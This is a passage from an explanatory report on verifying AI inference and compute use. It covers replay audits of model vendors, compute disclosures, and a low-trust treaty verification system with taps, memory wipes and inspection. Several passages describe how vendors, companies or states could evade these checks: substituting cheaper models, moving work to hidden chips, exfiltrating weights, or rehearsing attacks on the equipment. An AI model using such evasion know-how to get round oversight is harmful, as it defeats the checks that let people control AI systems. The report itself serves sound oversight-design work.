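*Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* points out that vendors of open-weight models often haven't been strictly vetted. Anthropic adds the case of a routing service, which passes requests to other companies and could secretly substitute a cheaper model. The customer may then not know which vendor to suspect, but replay still works because it tests the answer the customer received, whichever company produced it.

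Auditing a vendor takes little computation. Karvonen and colleagues audited each vendor of Llama 3.1 8B with about half a million tokens. By Cankaya's formula, replaying those tokens takes 8 × 10^15 operations, which an H100 running at 40% of its theoretical maximum finishes in about 20 seconds. That GPU time costs less than two cents, and loading the model probably takes longer than the check. At the other extreme, Moonshot's full test of a vendor takes about 240 GPU-hours, or $720.

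A customer needs to detect a vendor that routinely lowers quality to save money, not every bad answer. A weekly test is therefore enough for most purposes, and a customer who finds a problem can switch vendors the same day. The guarantee covers only requests like those in the test, so a customer should test with its ordinary prompts.

Who should pay for the checks is less clear. A customer that publishes the results of its checks helps the vendor's other customers, who have no reason to share the bill, so customers will probably run too few checks on their own. Moonshot has a better reason to pay, since a bad vendor harms the reputation of its models. Vendors could also check each other. Ong and colleagues designed TOPLOC's fingerprints so that other providers can verify them with a fraction of the original computation. A marketplace could rotate the work among its members, but it would need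 to guard against vendors that falsely report that a competitor failed.

Existing methods are enough for this use. Moonshot has published results for its vendors, and researchers have audited other vendors without asking permission. Wider support for seeds would help most because it would let customers replay ordinary traffic.

### Confirming that the tested model is the one in use

Evaluators test a model before release, but the company can later change its weights, number format or surrounding software. An auditor wants evidence that the evaluation still applies to what customers receive.

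A company can replay its own traffic at an overhead of 0.5% or less. An outside auditor without the weights could rely on attestation, if it trusts the chip maker and the security of the building, or ask for proofs. At the assumed rental price, 3,200 proofs of short requests would cost about $25, and the same number for average-length requests would cost at least $150 if FlashProve could handle them. Both amounts are far less than an auditor's wages. Companies have reasons besides cost not to offer proofs yet. FlashProve covers only 1,024 tokens at a time, and it proves an integer version of the model, which companies would first have to serve.

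Someone also has to define "the same model". In the Claude Code episode of spring 2026, the inference layer was unaffected, but changes outside it made the answers worse. If the declaration covers only the weights, a company could pass every check after such a change. If it also covers the system prompt and default settings, the company has to register a new version whenever it adjusts them, and the auditor has to decide which changes require new tests.

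An audit can usually wait for days. But a company that uses replay to stop thieves from hiding model weights in its outputs should check samples within hours, because its inference servers may send out a terabyte of text a day.

Interest in this kind of audit extends well beyond AI companies. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting hosted by the non-profits FAR.AI and the Center for AI Safety. Over 100 researchers and engineers discussed how third parties can get trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to the weights or the infrastructure.

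#### Auditing the whole company

Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures extend the audit from one model to everything a company runs. They are meant to let companies show that they have moved computing away from research that makes AI more capable. A company might publish its figures every two weeks, along with descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it classed as not improving capabilities, drawn at random in proportion to their compute. If 10% of the compute in this category were misclassified, 30 draws would have a 96% chance of including a misclassified project. At 1%, the chance would be only 26%, and a reader would still have to recognise that the project was misclassified.

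Dean and Larsen's proposal relies on the law for part of the assurance that other schemes get from computation. They want companies to report the figures first in the safety frameworks they publish under California's SB 53, and later in a channel that carries real liability, such as financial disclosures. They concede that the basic version isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but think auditors could limit the error to about 6% with additional measures.

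An error of six percentage points is small enough to detect a large change, such as the fall in their example from 66% of compute spent on capabilities research to 20%. But on a site of 100,000 GPUs, 6% is 6,000 GPUs, which is far too many to leave unexplained if the other side is a rival state.

### Checking an agreement between states

States have to expect deliberate cheating by an opponent with an intelligence service, and neither side trusts the other's chips. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, by Cankaya of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the most detailed plan for this case. It uses the network taps and sealed room described earlier.

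Cankaya imagines an agreement between the United States, China and others with rules such as these:

- Developers keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people can monitor it.
- They report every model during and after training, and commit to every saved version and its training data.
- They run only approved models, even internally.
- They block a list of illicit uses, such as fraud or covert influence campaigns.

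Cankaya thinks totals would not be enough to verify compliance with rules like these, because a site could report the right split between training and inference and still use an approved model for a banned purpose. He therefore wants evidence that identifies every individual pass through a model. Dean and Larsen use disclosures that consist mostly of totals, but they consider a case where a court can punish the companies and the rule is about how much computing goes where.

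#### Deterring a cheater

Cankaya borrows the idea of a covert adversary from the cryptographers Aumann and Lindell. Such an opponent cheats only if it expects to stay hidden. As with EigenAI's deposits, the verifier can deter it when

**probability of detection × cost of being caught > gain from cheating**

If cheating were worth $1 billion and getting caught cost $20 billion, a detection probability above 5% would be enough to deter it, so checking a small sample can help enforce a large agreement. But a software bug or a faulty memory chip can also cause a failed check, and a cheater will blame one of those. If that excuse were accepted for three in four detections, the detection probability would have to be above 20%. And if a state believed that cheating would bring a decisive military lead, no realistic penalty might outweigh the gain.

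Verification can tolerate some delay because the provider has already committed to its records. The verifier can re-examine them later with better software, so a cheater has to guess what future analysis will find. Verifiers still need to detect a large training run while it is under way, but such runs take weeks or months.

#### The cost of the low-trust system

Cankaya chose his targets of 10%, and ideally 1%, of the monitored hardware's cost because he expects political and commercial acceptance to depend on them. The 1% target looks difficult to meet because it would be €25 million for GPUs that cost €2.5 billion, and the hard drives for the worst-case traffic estimated earlier would alone cost about €26 million. Storing only the text would cut the cost of the drives to roughly a fifth. Replaying 1% of requests on three sets of machines would add 3%, but replaying 0.1% would add only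 0.3%. A total of a few percent seems plausible, excluding the wages of guards and inspectors.

The system also has to be quick to install. New AI hardware takes years to order and build, so Cankaya wants equipment made from parts already in production, which technicians can add to existing data centres within weeks or months.

#### AI 2040 and Amodo's prototypes

*AI 2040: Plan A*, by Larsen, Dean and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, describes a scenario in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Verification is one part of this political programme. It starts with inference only, so monitored sites may run approved models but not train new ones until verified training is introduced later.

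Amodo Design, an engineering firm, has begun to test parts that such a regime would need, including the memory wipe described earlier. In the firm's first test, wiping one rack reportedly took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Keeping solid-state drives out of the racks might cut the time to around 43 minutes.

Even if each wipe takes only 43 minutes, that time limits how often a site can do it. A daily wipe would take up 3% of the time, equivalent to losing 3,000 GPUs on the example site, and a weekly one would take up 0.4%. The post *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests wiping every few minutes, so that new weights disappear before a rack can send them out. Under the post's proposed limit of 100 kilobytes per second, though, a rack can send only 8.6 gigabytes a day, which is enough for a small model but less than 1% of a trillion-parameter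 model at 8 bits per parameter. Daily wipes may therefore be frequent enough against some kinds of training, although methods that exchange heavily compressed updates need far less bandwidth.

#### The alternative to paying

Nobody could enforce a treaty with these tools today. David (in Somerville) (2026), who says he is not an expert, writes in *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a pause on training agreed now would probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Verification would allow the data centres to restart. If so, even a large overhead could be acceptable, because the alternative would be keeping them shut down.

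If a data centre would otherwise be switched off, verification with a 10% overhead recovers most of its capacity, although the same overhead is a loss compared with running unmonitored. Even a check that used as much computing as the inference itself would leave 50,000 of the site's 100,000 GPUs for useful work. Governments that expect a shutdown should therefore accept much higher overheads than Cankaya's 10%, at least until a check that uses less computing is ready.

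### Whether to begin with inference only

In *Why we shouldn’t go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against placing all or most technical and political bets on that approach. She doesn't call it useless, want the field to stop working on it, or argue for tackling training verification head-on. In her account, inference-only verification can support a coordinated global pause, because monitored computers only run permitted models. Training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits such as a maximum number of operations, is probably harder but allows agreements under which some training continues.

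Inference is technically much easier to verify than training because each request is nearly self-contained. To replay a request, a verifier needs the approved weights, the prompt, the settings and the batch sizes. A prompt of a million tokens takes up about 4 megabytes. To replay one step of training, the verifier needs the model's state just before that step. For a trillion-parameter model, this typically means 2 terabytes of weights and 8 terabytes of running averages that guide the next update, which together are 2.5 million times as much data as the prompt. The weights also change at every step, so the verifier can't reuse one approved copy for every check.

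Starting with inference might also give governments more time. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* guesses that developers would need at least a year to find training methods that work around measures such as memory wipes and accurate replay. Installing these measures might also take a year, so governments would have about two years in total to develop something better. The guess assumes that AI systems don't greatly speed up the research, but an agreement to slow AI would matter most when they do.

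The case against relying on inference-only checks depends mainly on which agreement governments are likely to sign. If they stop all frontier training, these checks fit the agreement. If they agree to something like Dean and Larsen's example, where capabilities research still gets 20% of compute, these checks can't verify it, because they permit no training. Governments that had worked only on verifying inference would also eventually have to choose between extending the pause and resuming training without a way to check it.

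Permitted inference can also contribute to training. A monitored site could openly use an approved model to generate answers for reinforcement learning, and a hidden site could then train on them. In Dean and Larsen's example, customer traffic that feeds into training takes up 2% of all compute. Replay can confirm that the approved model generated those answers, but not what someone will do with them.

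AI 2040's plan to deploy inference verification before training verification therefore seems reasonable, since the inference tools are closer to ready and much of the equipment would serve both. Lui's warning applies to the budget, because training verification is the harder problem and work on it needs to start early even if governments deploy it second.

### Work that moves to unmonitored hardware

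If monitored computers are slower or more awkward to use, companies may move their serious work elsewhere, leaving the verifier to watch unimportant work. This incentive grows with the overhead. For a site that rents for $2.6 billion a year, avoiding a 0.5% overhead would save $13 million annually, which hardly justifies the trouble and the risk of getting caught. At 10%, moving would save $263 million. If the verifier insisted on one of the slowest deterministic modes described earlier, almost everyone would want to leave.

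Engineers may care more about their time than about throughput. A rule that stopped them from changing their software would put them off using verification, even if the check used almost no compute. For inference, recording the batch and software versions avoids much of this problem. The problem is worse for training, which changes more often and involves more software.

However, someone who wants to do prohibited work needs unmonitored hardware even when monitoring adds no overhead. Lifland (2026) argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company can evade almost any limit on AI research by doing the prohibited work on computers that nobody effectively monitors. This holds even for limits not defined in terms of compute, such as a delay before a company may use a new model internally. Lowering the overhead keeps honest users on monitored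 machines but does not address hidden machines, which need their own controls.

The AI Futures Project thinks such controls are feasible. According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the companies and factories that make AI chips are all in the United States, China or countries under their close influence. The two governments could order them to sell only to licensed customers, and send auditors and inspectors to check. Most existing chips are in data centres too large and power-hungry to hide, and inspectors could trace most of the others through sales records from companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The project estimates that governments could find 98.5% of existing chips.

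The missing 1.5% gives a standard for how tight monitoring should be. In a world with 100 sites like the one in the example, it would be 150,000 GPUs. If a cheater can divert less than about 1.5% of the monitored computing, it gets more computing from hidden chips, and tighter monitoring brings diminishing returns. Dean and Larsen's 6% error and the tightest limit from power readings described earlier, 5.9%, are both about four times too large by this standard. The standard is only approximate, because models trained on hidden chips can also learn from answers that monitored chips generate.

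A voluntary scheme is easier to evade, because a company can disclose its own computing and rent more from someone else without reporting it. Dean and Larsen list this among the attacks that worry them most. They want each disclosure to state that the company isn't doing this, so that a company hiding rented computing would at least have to make a false statement.

### Obstacles other than compute

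Sampling keeps the computing for most checks within a few percent, so other problems will often decide whether anyone adopts them.

**Confidentiality.** AI companies worry less about losing their weights through a slow leak than about losing ideas. If a sealed room leaked 1,000 bits per second, a trillion-parameter model at 8 bits per parameter would take about 250 years to leak, but a 10-kilobyte description of a new training method would take 80 seconds. Customers' prompts are just as short. This is why Cankaya puts so much effort into controlling what leaves the room. Even so, a company may still refuse verification by a foreign government.

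His plan for physical inspection calls for continuous monitoring of who enters the data centre, which devices they touch, the cabling of the taps, the outer perimeter, and unusual radio signals or sounds from the servers. Inspectors would also pick components at random and take some to a laboratory. The plan doesn't cover how to secure construction and the supply chain, where an attacker could replace a device before monitoring begins.

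Sampling can also reduce some of this labour. Kimpson's electrical-current sensor does not rely on data reported by the GPU, but someone has to clamp one around the supply cable. With sensors on 300 randomly chosen GPUs, a verifier would have a 95% chance of covering at least one GPU in a training run that used 1% of the site's GPUs. This works only if the operator can't tell which GPUs are monitored, so inspectors might have to fit dummy sensors to the rest.

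The designs for rival states have never faced a determined attacker. A state could build a copy of the equipment, rehearse an attack in secret until it worked reliably, then use it once on the real system. Cankaya replies that the attack would have to defeat every layer at once, and that open testing should find many weaknesses first. Nobody can yet judge whether these defenses would be enough, because no complete system exists to test.

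**False alarms.** Cankaya expects the system to screen millions of workloads a day. At five million a day, a false-alarm rate of one in a million would produce five daily disputes between governments that already distrust each other. The two sides would have to agree in advance on how an investigation proceeds, who sees what at each stage and how it ends. Cankaya leaves these rules open, and reducing the computational overhead would not settle them.

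Few engineers work on any of this. Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a workshop on verifying AI treaties, which he calls the first of its kind. The Future of Life Institute initiated it, and about 40 people attended, including independent researchers and staff from companies, think tanks and universities.
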